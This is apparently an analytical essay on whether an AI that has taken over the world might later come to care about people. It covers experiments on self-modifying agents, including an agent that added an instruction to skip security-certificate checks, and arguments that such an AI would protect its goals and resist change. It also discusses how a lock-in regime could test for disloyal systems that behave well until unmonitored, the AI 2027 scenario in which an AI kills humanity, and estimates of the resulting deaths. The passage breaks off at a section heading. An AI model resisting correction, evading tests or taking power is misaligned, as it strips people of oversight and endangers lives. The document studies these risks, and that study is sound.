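If a ruling AI kept whichever versions of itself built factories fastest, traits that happened to go with fast building would spread. Concern for people could spread too, for instance if it came with a general carefulness that prevented accidents, but it seems more likely to decline because sparing inhabited land slows construction. Soubki and colleagues also found, in a simplified setting where exact calculation was possible, that a trait cannot spread if it appears in no output. Selection of this kind could therefore strengthen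 an existing faint concern for people but could not create one.

### Experiments on systems that alter themselves

**Agents that rewrite their values.** In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 5 a program to improve over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. At the start of each session, the agent read a short statement of values. The "openness" statement favoured bold changes, and its opposite, "conservation", led to smaller and simpler programs. Two other statements expressed self-enhancement and concern for others. For comparison, some agents read that they had no values, and others read an irrelevant text.

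In the main experiments, the researchers restored the original statement before every session. In a follow-up on one task, a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, the agents could edit their values and keep their edits in later sessions. The researchers ran each of the six versions ten times.

| Starting statement | Average final score with fixed values | Average final score with editable values |
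|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |

The gap between the best and worst of the six averages shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. According to a preliminary reading, most of the rewritten statements became highly specific to the task and tended to grow to several times their original length. The task seems to have gradually replaced the values that the agents started with. If a ruling AI revised its stated values in this way while working on industrial growth, those values would probably become about industrial growth. But Liang and colleagues measured scores on one task, not goals or safety, and the model's weights never changed. The starting values also still had some influence, since openness still had the highest average and conservation the lowest.

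In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether restoring the original self-description of an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini would also restore its original behaviour. The original description instructed the agent to be careful and open about uncertainty, and an edited version instructed it to be brief and decisive. After the agent had built up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place.

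A second model rated the agent's answers to five difficult workplace problems. The agent scored 2.0 for decisiveness with the original description, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the reversal, so about two thirds of the change remained ((5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68). After the reversal, the agent's behaviour also matched its own description poorly.

This would matter after a takeover because a ruling AI that found an unwanted change in one of its copies might restore the official goals without removing the change. Likewise, a helpful edit to the AI's stated goals might do little if its memories still reflected the old ones. But the experiment consisted of one edit and one reversal. In a follow-up with two other small models and 240 answers, much of the difference again remained after the reversal. This time, however, the memories were 50 unrelated technical questions and answers, and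 making the edit without any memories changed the answers by about as much as remained after the reversal. Tallam therefore couldn't tell whether the memories had preserved the edit or any change in context would have altered the answers.

**Answers revised over many cycles.** *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on 189 problems in programming, mathematics and truthfulness. The model tried to improve its answers for up to 20 cycles. In each cycle, software evaluated the answer and wrote a prompt asking for a better one. A "Goal Drift Index" compared the new answer with the first one. It weighted changes in meaning at 0.38, in the statistical distribution of answers at 0.29, in structure at 0.21 and in vocabulary at 0.12.

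The index rose at first and levelled off after three to five cycles. Its averages for the three subjects were between 0.32 and 0.35, below a warning threshold of 0.44 that came from a trial with only three cycles per problem. This is weak evidence that goals are stable. The index measures how much the answers change, so correcting a mistake also counts as drift. The software was also supposed to stop a run once the index crossed the threshold, which partly explains why the averages stayed below it. Sahoo and colleagues ran no comparison without these safeguards, and they give two conflicting figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of problems that reached a stable answer.

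### Too few updates to show the long-run pattern

Some experiments have found a steadier loss of safe behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), every model became less safe after training on material it had generated itself, and the losses accumulated with each step. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that initially aligned agents moved towards unaligned behaviour when they were repeatedly rewarded for breaking the rules, and that agents also picked up such behaviour by imitating each other. Both studies were designed to look for harm, however, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that existing research does not establish how often systems drift when nobody is attacking them.

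A changed priority must also persist to count as lasting drift. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) makes this point and asks whether the new priority becomes part of the system's stored state or its way of updating itself, and influences later decisions. Pu and colleagues describe a change that persisted. An agent that wrote instructions for another agent encountered tasks with unverified security certificates and added an instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code, even after further rounds on clean tasks. A helpful change might persist in the same way if it barely interfered with a ruling AI's other goals and no check was designed to detect it.

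The greatest weakness of this research is how few updates it covers.

| Study | What changed | Consecutive updates | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallam | Self-description and memory | One edit and one reversal | Style of answers |
| Liang and colleagues | Program and stated values | 15 | Task scores |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Answers to a problem | Up to 20 | Difference from the first answer |
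| Soubki and colleagues | Weights | 100 | Following wrong suggestions |

The survey by Pu and colleagues shows the same pattern. One study it covers followed political bias in a language model over three updates, and another followed image classifiers over ten generations. The longest ran for 500 rounds, but it simulated two groups of users and did not involve a language model. Pu and colleagues call it an open question whether alignment persists over longer sequences of updates when a system also revises how it improves itself.

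An AI that updated itself once a day would complete 20 updates in less than three weeks and 3,650 in ten years. Suppose an experiment found a 10% chance that a system's goals change within 20 updates. If the chance per update stayed constant, a change within ten years would be practically certain. If the chance per update fell in inverse proportion to the number of updates, as in the population simulation, the chance of a change within ten years would be about 25%. If drift stopped after 20 updates, the ten-year chance would be 10%.

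## An AI regime built to keep its goals

The agents in these experiments had no way to protect their goals, but an AI that ruled the world could use a large share of its resources to protect its own. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that once AI can do any task as well as a human, it will be possible to build an institution that pursues fixed goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions, provided that most of the world's economic and military power supports it. They only briefly discuss how likely anyone is to build one.

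Human regimes have seldom lasted long, but for reasons that may not apply to an AI. Foreign armies invade them, leaders die, new technologies favour new values, and soldiers or officials rebel. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war. A world government has no foreign enemies, software does not age, and a regime that runs on loyal AI systems doesn't depend on human soldiers. Finnveden and colleagues are least certain about the part of this argument that assumes the AI systems would stay loyal.

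Far less stability than this, about a century, would be enough to decide the fate of the people alive at a takeover.

### Why an AI would protect its goals

An agent is more likely to reach a goal if it still has that goal later. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. If someone changed the robot's goals so that it also valued checkers, it would play less chess, which would be a loss by its present standards. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their *utility functions*, the rules by which they score possible outcomes.

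In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this aim goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will often change its plans when it learns something new. An AI that wants as much industry as possible might switch from steel to aluminium, but it would have no reason to switch from industry to protecting people.

According to Bostrom, even an agent that tries to keep its final goals might change them to win the trust of partners who can inspect them, because others care what its goals are, or because it has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete a part of its goals that takes more resources to store and process than it is likely to be worth. *Rational agents have universal drives* adds that a very poor system might accept payment for a change in its goals, and a defeated one might give up some of them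 to escape destruction.

Few of these exceptions would apply to a victorious AI. It would have no partners to reassure, no shortage of money and no enemy able to destroy it, so people would have to bargain for any change in its goals before the takeover. A wish to become compassionate would help only if the AI had it from the start. Saving storage could even harm people. If the AI's goals included a minor clause about sparing humans, and only a few thousand humans were left, the AI might delete the clause because it would hardly ever affect a decision, although keeping it would take almost no storage.

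### What the mathematics proves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent would leave its own goals alone. In their model, every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the utility function, or the rule for choosing actions, that the agent will have in the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time. Whether it wants to depends on how it evaluates the future:

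- A *hedonistic* agent judges future events by the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent judges them by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts how its modified self would act.

Their example is a chess program that discovers it can replace its goal of winning with a function that gives every situation the top score of 1. Suppose it wins 90% of its games if it keeps its goal and 10% if it makes the change, because it would then play carelessly. Each game counts for 10% less than the one before. Winning 90% of the games is worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9.

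| Agent | Value it expects if it keeps its goal | Value it expects if it replaces its goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9 | 10 | Replaces the goal |
| Ignorant | 9 | 9 | Is indifferent and may replace the goal by accident |
| Realistic | 9 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

The main theorem states that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal rule for choosing actions, every rule it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations it encounters. In the proof, switching to a worse rule would lower the expected value of the agent's present action, so an agent that is acting optimally does not make that switch. Its next rule is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to each rule after that.

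This result rests on the strong assumptions that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do and that nobody else can modify it. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its inputs, for instance by hacking the chessboard to show a win. The most important limit is that ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in the model. The theorem shows that a far-sighted AI would not deliberately replace its goals, but they might still change over years of learning.

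Two of the model's other results could matter after a takeover. A hedonistic ruler might give itself a goal that any situation satisfies. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might then care only about its own survival and be very hard to stop. It might also stop caring whether it survived, in which case the factories might stop, though it still would not protect anyone. A realistic ruler that was still learning what to value would have a reason to stop learning, because learning more could change its present goals. Stopping would end any chance of its learning to value people.

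### Storing goals without errors

An AI that wants to keep its goals also needs a reliable record of them. Computers can use error correction for this, and the simplest kind is to store several copies and let the majority decide. Suppose there are three copies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption before the next repair, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them fail:

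3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

This is about 3 in a million. Each additional pair of copies makes a failure nearly 300 times less likely. The table assumes one repair a day.

| Copies | Chance that the majority fails before the next repair | Chance of a failure within 1,000 years | Chance of a failure within a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
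| 3 | 3 in a million | 67% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 0.4% | 97% |
| 7 | 1 in 29 billion | 0.001% | 1.3% |
| 9 | 1 in 8 trillion | 0.000005% | 0.005% |

Real computer memory is far more reliable than this. If one bit in 67 billion flipped each day, keeping five copies of every bit and repairing errors daily would give a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without an error.

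*AGI and Lock-in* cites a theorem that more efficient codes can make the chance of error in a long message as small as anyone wants, with only a small constant factor of extra storage. Computation can be protected in a similar way if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common result. A calculation of w steps then takes a number of steps proportional to w × log(w), so doubling the length of a long calculation slightly more than doubles the number of steps needed.

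All of this assumes that errors are independent. But a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the regime would also have to spread its copies around the world. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. A natural disaster could threaten civilisation worldwide mainly by filling the air with enough dust to block the sun for a few years, and an AI with other sources of energy could survive that.

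Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, accepts this argument and looks for ways to make such a regime less stable, such as adding random noise to an AI's weights or building in regular restarts. But it notes that the restarts would fail if the AI could modify its own design, and an AI able to take over the world probably could.

### Changes that come from correct learning

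Error correction preserves stored data and makes programs run correctly, but as Finnveden and colleagues admit, it doesn't prevent changes that result from processing data correctly. A ruling AI has to learn new facts and adjust its rules of thumb. If its goals were in a separate file, it could do this without changing them. But human values seem to consist of many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, which new experiences can alter. Today's language models have no separate file of goals either, since whatever they have learned to value is in the same weights as everything else they know.

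The meaning of a goal can change even if its wording is perfectly preserved. Suppose a regime's original goal is to expand industry everywhere except on land where humans live. Decades later, it learns how to copy a human brain into a computer, and it has to decide whether the copy is a human and whether a data centre full of copies is inhabited land. Depending on its answers, the AI might leave the last human settlements alone or move everyone into computers and build on the land.

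### How a regime could limit drift

*AGI and Lock-in* describes several ways to keep an institution stable even if its individual AI systems sometimes drift. The institution could reset systems that do routine work to a thoroughly tested state every day, so that they never have time to drift far. This doesn't work for AI researchers, who would make no progress if they forgot everything each evening. They could instead have supervisors, copies of themselves that spend much less time on the subject and must approve every new insight or design.

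For important decisions, the regime could start fresh copies of the original AI and tell them only what they need to judge the case. Since the choice and order of facts might influence the copies, the regime would give each one a different summary and then have them compare their views. It would have reason to suspect drift if their verdict depended on the order in which they had heard the arguments, or if a well-informed copy reached a conclusion that a less informed one firmly rejected after hearing a fair summary. But a fair summary is hard to define, because leaving out one fact can make a good decision sound terrible.

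Majority votes among many such judges can remove drift that is effectively random, as in the earlier example with eleven copies, but they can't correct a change that all the judges share. If one decision in a thousand involves a fact that changes every judge's values in the same way, the risk stays at one in a thousand no matter how many judges the regime adds.

The regime could also keep testing its systems in simulated situations, including crises in which a disloyal system could do great harm. Testers who are at least as capable as the system can design tests that it doesn't recognise as tests. But some situations can't be simulated, because they unfold over many years or include something that is easy to recognise but hard to produce, such as the factors of a very large number. A disloyal system could behave well until it met one of these. Finnveden and colleagues suggest extra supervision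 in such cases, along with tools for reading a system's internal computations. In a rough calculation with made-up numbers, they assume that a human-level AI could understand 50,000 of a neural network's parameters in 50 days. At that speed, 20 million copies would need 50 days to check a system with a trillion parameters. A world government could run such a check occasionally, but not every night.

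If some argument kept changing the judges' values, the regime could train weak AI systems to recognise it and keep it from reaching any other systems. It could also stop philosophical inquiry. Finnveden and colleagues concede that regimes that kept thinking about ethics might all come to behave similarly, for example if there are objective moral truths. That could help people if the regimes' shared conclusions included concern for them. But Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Even if some moral truths would motivate every fully rational being, an AI could be extremely good at planning without being able to grasp them.

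These methods would remove helpful changes along with all the others, so they could greatly reduce the chance of help. In the earlier worked example, that chance was 99% within 500 years. If the regime's precautions lowered the rate of goal changes from one every ten years to one every 10,000 years, it would fall to 0.5%.

The regime's structure would also affect the outcome. *AGI and Lock-in* tentatively favours a central authority that interprets the goals, with checks to confirm that all other systems are motivated to follow it, because separate interpretations could diverge and lead to conflict. Central control would probably make changes to the goals rarer, but if the authority did come to care about people, the change would reach the whole regime.

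### The years before the goals are secure

Finnveden and colleagues explicitly do not discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. They assume that an institution's founders have learned how to align AI systems with its goals. They expect alignment to be easier for a dominant institution than for today's developers, because the institution can use slow and expensive methods without losing to a rival and doesn't need AI that is smarter than humans. A victorious AI would have the same advantages, and it could store its data just as safely.

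However, a takeover of this kind happens because developers failed to align an AI, and the AI that wins may not know how to align other AI systems either. It could put the problem off by running copies of itself instead of building successors. But the copies could come into conflict if each cared mainly about its own survival, and their goals might diverge as they learned different things. The AI also might not know exactly what its own goals were. If it wrote down a slightly wrong version, error correction would preserve the mistake.

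Goal changes therefore seem most likely in the first years. The AI would be learning to run an unfamiliar world, its safeguards would be new, and it would have strong reasons to build more capable successors. But Bostrom points out that a ruler unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could threaten it. Such an AI might delay building successors and expand its industry more slowly. This would give people more time but leave fewer occasions for the AI's goals to change.

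Nobody knows how long this early period would last, and it could be very short. An AI that thought 1,000 times as fast as a human could do thirty years of thinking about its own alignment in 11 days, although experiments might take longer.

How long the AI takes to secure its goals matters a great deal. Suppose its goals change once every two years on average until it secures them, and never afterwards. Suppose also that each change has a 10% chance of producing goals that favour people, whatever the AI's goals were before, and that the goals become secure at a random time.

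| Average time until the goals are secure | Chance of at least one helpful change before then | Chance that the goals favour people when they become permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2% | 2% |
| 5 years | 20% | 7% |
| 50 years | 71% | 10% |

The last two columns differ because a later change can undo a helpful one. This is why the chance in the last column never rises above 10%, however long the early period lasts. An AI that had begun to care about people would have as much reason as any other agent to protect its new goals. If it could secure them at once, the middle column would give the chance of lasting help. But its goals would be changing at this stage largely because it had not yet learned how to secure them. The true figure would probably lie between the two columns.

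### Competition among AIs

One might object that competition among AIs will keep changing their goals. Making sure that a successor shares one's goals takes time and resources. AIs that skipped this work could build successors faster, spread further and gradually replace the careful ones. Goals would then keep evolving as long as the competition lasted.

*AGI and Lock-in* replies that an advantage of this kind matters only between rivals of similar strength. Suppose a careless faction starts with 1% of the world's industry and doubles it every year, while the dominant regime grows by only 90% a year because of its checks. The faction would need about 90 years to catch up, and the regime could shut it down at any time before then. In most cases, the regime would need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving to settle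 unclaimed parts of space.

This reply is weaker if several AIs with different goals take over together, or if copies inside the regime keep competing because the regime gives more resources to those that build fastest. But Finnveden and colleagues suggest that human groups with different values could jointly design an AI that pursues a compromise between them and has the power to enforce it. Rival AIs might also agree to stop competing in this way, which could lead to lock-in.

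If competition did continue, it would keep goals changing often, but few of the changes would be likely to help people, because sparing land slows expansion.

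## How soon and how many people would die after a takeover

The time available for a helpful change in the AI's goals depends partly on why it kills people, if it kills any. Some people might die while the AI is fighting for power, and others only years later, when its factories reach the places where they live.

### A takeover with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI. It follows a fictional American company racing a Chinese rival. In one of its two endings, the company keeps racing and its AI takes over the world.

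| Date | What happens in this ending |
|---|---|
| December 2027 | Humans probably have their last real chance to control their own future |
| Mid-2028 | The AI controls the company's computers, and officials almost always follow its advice |
| Late 2029 | People realise that they are obsolete and that the AIs could overpower them |
| Early 2030 | For about three months, factories and solar panels spread around the areas where people live |
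| Mid-2030 | The AI kills everyone, most of them within hours, and robots scan the victims' brains |
| 2035 | Laboratories and data centres have reshaped the Earth's surface, and only genomes and brain scans are left of humanity |

If the takeover dates from December 2027, people live under AI rule for about two and a half years. A later date is also defensible, because in 2028 the AI still needs permission for major decisions and relies on human workers to build its factories. That period shrinks to little more than six months if the takeover dates from late 2029. At the earlier example's rate of one helpful change per century, the chance of such a change is 2.5% within two and a half years and 0.5% within six months.

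The ruling AI's goals change during this time. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs replace themselves with a common successor, whose goals are a compromise between theirs. But the two had already agreed to support each other against humans, so the compromise doesn't help people.

The American AI also thinks roughly 200 times as fast as a human, so it would do some 500 years of thinking in two and a half years. If helpful changes came once per century of thinking instead of once per calendar century, one would almost certainly arrive in time. *AI 2027* rules this out by having the AI secure its goals early. By November 2027, it understands its own mind and knows how to build successors that serve its aims.

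The AI keeps the brain scans for study or possible revival, and *AI 2027* says in a footnote that "arguably" only a few people died. Redwood Research would count most of these people as dead, since its definition includes anyone whose brain an AI copies against their considered wishes. The scans could help only if a later AI were able and willing to revive people from them.

The scenario's writers never treated these dates as certain. When they published it, 2027 was their single most likely year for AI to reach human level, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. In November 2026, a group that includes several of them moved its forecasts earlier (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The group relied on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that perhaps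 80% of the speed-up is due to AI. This would put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Everyone in the group now expects that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

This revision makes the scenario start sooner but doesn't necessarily shorten the time between takeover and killing. The AI spends most of that time building robots and factories and gaining people's trust, and faster AI research may not speed these up as much. If every date moved five months earlier, the killing would come in early 2030, still two and a half years after the takeover.

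### An estimate over many possible takeovers

*AI 2027* describes a single path. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in 2025 that, averaged across many kinds of takeover, about 50% of the people now alive would die. The outcomes in that average range from almost no deaths to the death of everyone, and Greenblatt put the chance of extinction at about 25%. These are informed guesses from a post that Greenblatt describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

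There are three causes of death in the estimate, each with its own figures.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% of people in expectation | 15% |
| Seizing power or holding on to it | About 25% of people in expectation, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5%, on the same condition |
| A wish to kill people or to alter them drastically | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

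The seizure of power could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most of humanity. A weaker AI would have more reason to kill, because it would be less sure of winning without doing so. An AI with only partial control might kill people to protect its position, and failed attempts by other AIs could cause many deaths before one succeeded. But an AI that temporarily needed human allies would have a reason to avoid mass killing.

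Greenblatt thinks it is unlikely but possible that an AI would want to harm people. Humans are prominent in an AI's training, so it might acquire goals specifically about them. After reflecting on its goals, however, it would probably prefer ones less tied to the particular people who happen to be alive. Another AI, or even aliens, might also threaten people to extract something from whoever cares about them, which could lead to outcomes worse than death.

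To combine the chances of extinction, one can multiply the chances of surviving each cause:

0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96 ≈ 0.78

This leaves a 22% chance of extinction, close to Greenblatt's rounded figure of 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die from all causes together. The expected share of deaths is then:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The estimate doesn't include dates. It treats a world in which the last person dies after two years the same as one in which the last person dies after 290, because both fall within its 300-year limit. But if helpful changes in the AI's goals happen once per century on average, the chance that one comes in time is 2% in the first case and 94% in the second.

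### The price of sparing people

If an AI cared nothing for people and had no outside reason to keep them alive, Greenblatt would expect everyone to die, probably as a side effect of industrial growth. The estimate is much lower than 100% mainly because sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources.

The AI would mainly lose time by keeping people alive, because it would have to build a little more slowly or give them shelter. Greenblatt expects this to delay its expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. An AI that planned to expand into space would lose resources by waiting, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. Suppose, roughly, that the resources within reach shrink steadily to nothing over ten billion years. A month's delay would then lose 1 part in 120 billion of them, and a year's delay 1 part in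 10 billion. Greenblatt estimates the loss at well under a billionth. Keeping people only as computer simulations of their brains might mean losing about a trillionth.

Even a very faint wish to keep people alive could therefore be enough for an AI to do so. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that it would have such a motive. The motive could be left over from training, or the AI might expect to meet aliens who would trade with it for living humans. A more speculative possibility is acausal trade, in which parties that cannot communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices.

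In about 20% of cases, Greenblatt expects a faint motive to fail, for one of three reasons.

Some AIs might value the near future much more than the distant future. If an AI valued each year 1% less than the one before, a month's delay would reduce the value it expected by about 1 part in 1,200. Greenblatt sees a problem once the loss from a month's delay is much more than 1 part in a million, and a discount of only 0.0012% a year produces a loss of 1 part in a million. The argument therefore depends on an AI that is far more patient than most people, or one that cares about humans more than faintly. Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they would gain less from a victory that took a long time and would be more willing to accept a deal.

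**Races between AIs.** If several AIs are competing to expand and cannot agree to stop, even a short delay can cause an AI to lose much of its share. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every month, and one pauses for a month to make room for people. It ends up with a third of the total instead of half. If doubling takes a year, its share falls only to 49%, but that loss is still far larger than a billionth.

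An AI with a weak preference for sparing people might neglect to act on it. Human organisations are bad at pursuing minor goals unrelated to the rest of their work, even when doing so would take few resources. Greenblatt considers this plausible but unlikely for an AI that is already running a huge industrial expansion.

With these figures, a faint motive exists and is strong enough in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of takeovers. Greenblatt also sees a 30% chance that the AI cares more, giving people over a thousandth of its concern. This would overcome most of the obstacles, so the chance of failure falls from 20% to 15% and the 68% rises to 0.85 × 0.85 = 72%. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly, which leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including the 15% chance that it kills everyone.

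The AI in *AI 2027* fits the argument in one respect. It builds around people for three months and kills them when they get in the way, although it could have spared them with very little sacrifice. *AI 2027* can tell the story this way because it gives the AI that shaped the victorious AI's goals almost no concern for humans.

### Would a little concern be enough?

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an indifferent AI would leave no survivors. Plants and animals contain energy that the AI could use to build faster, and Soares argues that it could take this energy as well as the Sun's much larger supply. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze, so people would die even if the AI never attacked them. People could also build a second superintelligence, and Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill them than to guard against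 that. One commenter replied that even several AI guards for each person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

Greenblatt accepts that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone. The disagreement is about whether an AI would care slightly about humans, and whether that would save anyone. Soares holds that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". Yudkowsky argues that human kindness came from many accidents, such as early humans' need to trade favours, their tendency to live near relatives, and their use of empathy to predict what others would do. Because AI systems develop differently, he sees little reason to expect them to be kind.

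Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, disagreed in a comment on Soares's post. He estimated that sparing humanity would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. A trillionth of what humanity earns in a year is about $100. People happily spend far more than that on protecting the environment, respecting gods they don't believe in and many other minor concerns. Christiano thought the chance that an AI would have some such concern for people could be as low as 50%, but not 10%.

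In a later exchange with Soares, Christiano answered the argument that human kindness arose by accident. He argued that if ten unrelated features of human history all made people kinder, kindness cannot depend on one rare coincidence, and another kind of mind might well have its own features that favour kindness. AI systems learn to imitate people who are often kind, and their training rewards them for treating people well. The more separate preferences a mind has, the more likely at least one of them favours the weak.

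Soares replied that most ways of caring a little would not give people a good future, an argument that later appeared on the book's companion site. An AI might prefer some improved version of humans to the ones who exist. It might grant people's wishes so literally that they ruined themselves, or change people until they no longer resembled their former selves. Christiano thought this made kindness sound harder than it is. He argued that a helper with even a little concern for people's wishes would try something else if they strongly objected to its help. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to expect that an AI might keep and distort people instead of killing them. Many of those people would still count as dead under Redwood Research's definition.

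Another objection is that an AI with a slight preference for sparing humans might still give up nothing to spare them. Someone who likes apples a little and peaches a lot may spend their whole fruit budget on peaches. Similarly, if an AI had to give up one galaxy to spare the Earth, it might keep the galaxy, even if it had a billion others. Greenblatt replies that "caring slightly" here means being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large that amount is. This definition makes the argument valid but its premise stronger, because an AI could like humans somewhat without being willing to give up that share of its resources for them.

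The evidence about current systems does not settle the matter. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) includes guesses by three of the scenario's authors about the goals of an AI able to automate AI research. They gave chances of 70%, 40% and 50% that its goals would prominently include an unintended version of what developers wanted. Some concern for people could survive in this form. They also gave chances of 40%, 90% and 80% that the AI would weigh several goals against each other, which would let a minor goal have some effect. But these guesses describe an AI that has not yet turned against its developers in the scenario, where further training gradually removes its initial concern for people.

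Much of Greenblatt's estimate therefore depends on the 85%. In a comment on Redwood Research's post, one reader accepted the reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. If the figure were 15% and the others stayed the same, a sufficient motive would exist in 13% of takeovers instead of 72%. With Christiano's 50%, it would exist in 43%.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

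John Clark Levin, who responded to Greenblatt's estimate in 2026, doubts that intermediate outcomes are likely. He expects superintelligent AI to kill either few people or almost everyone.

One of Levin's reasons is that people would fight back. If the oceans began to boil, the survivors would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Levin also points out that societies under attack tend to hold out for a while and then collapse. Hospitals can keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians from a massacre until it loses. Similarly, most aircraft accidents kill nobody, but roughly half of those with at least one death kill everyone on board. Finally, Levin expects some AIs to behave irrationally, and such an AI might kill people even if doing so badly damaged its own interests.

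These arguments apply best to an open conflict. *AI 2027* describes a takeover in which nobody resists, because the AI has won over governments and most people are comfortable. In a discussion of the estimate, Greenblatt added that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that the AI in this scenario would have gained almost nothing by killing people sooner. The comparison with aircraft is also weak in one respect, because passengers all go through the same crash, while factories would reach different countries at different times.

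Levin's figures cover all futures with superintelligent AI, including those without a takeover. They give a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. For takeovers alone, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. The numbers agree if takeovers make up exactly the 29% and the 8%, and if half of humanity dies on average in the intermediate cases:

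(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89

On this reading, the futures with few deaths are those without a takeover. A takeover would cause extinction or leave only a tiny remnant of humanity in 29 of 37 cases (78%).

| Estimate for the case of a takeover | Extinction or close to it | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, in an early comment on Soares's post | 50% chance that over 99% of people die, including a 33% chance of extinction | None |
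| Greenblatt, in a later edit to that comment | About 20% chance that over 99% die | About 40% chance that over half die |
| Greenblatt in 2025 | About 25% chance of extinction | About 50% of people die in expectation |
| Christiano | None | About 50% chance that billions die |
| Levin in 2026 | 78% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant | About 89% of people die in expectation |

Greenblatt's figures changed considerably within a few years without any new evidence from an actual takeover, so differences of ten or twenty percentage points in this table mean little. The gap between 25% and 78% matters more, because it affects how likely it is that a human population would be left to help if the AI's goals changed late.

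### Which deaths a change of goals could prevent

People killed in the fight for power would die before the AI wins or soon afterwards, so a change in its goals would almost always come too late for them. Only what happens before the takeover can help them, for instance if developers give the AI a strong concern for people or if the AI has less reason to fear humans.

Greenblatt's figures allow a rough timeline of the deaths, though Greenblatt does not give one. If the three causes are independent and the fight for power comes first, the fight kills 25% of people in expectation. Expansion then kills 30% of the survivors, or about 22% of the original population. A wish to harm people adds 3 or 4%, for a total close to Greenblatt's 50%. Roughly half of the expected deaths would therefore happen during the fight for power, too early for almost any goal drift to prevent them.

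The 22% who die from expansion are about 1.8 billion people. The table shows how many of them a helpful change would save on average if such changes came once a century. It ignores deaths from old age and assumes all deaths from expansion happen at the same time.

| Time from takeover to the deaths from expansion | Chance of a helpful change in time | People saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% | 4 million |
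| 2.5 years | 2.5% | 44 million |
| 10 years | 10% | 170 million |
| 30 years | 26% | 470 million |

A change of goals might also prevent deaths from expansion more easily than deaths from other causes, because the change could be very small. Greenblatt estimates that in 15% of takeovers the AI lacks even a faint motive to keep humans alive. In another 13% (0.85 × 0.15), the AI has such a motive but doesn't act on it because of impatience, competition or neglect. In the first group, it would be enough in most cases for the AI to become willing to give up a billionth of its resources. In the second group, the AI would have to start caring much more, become more patient or start acting on the concern it already had. If several AIs were racing each other, a change in one of them might not help, because the others would keep building and the one that slowed down would lose influence.

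An AI that judges the future by its present goals, like the realistic agent in the model by Everitt and colleagues, would have no reason to spare people just in case its goals changed later. Killing people is irreversible and waiting a year would set the AI back little, but it gains nothing by keeping options open for goals it does not have. It would have a reason to wait only if it was unsure what its present goals required, or if it thought that living people might still be useful to it.

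## Gradual loss of human power without mass killing

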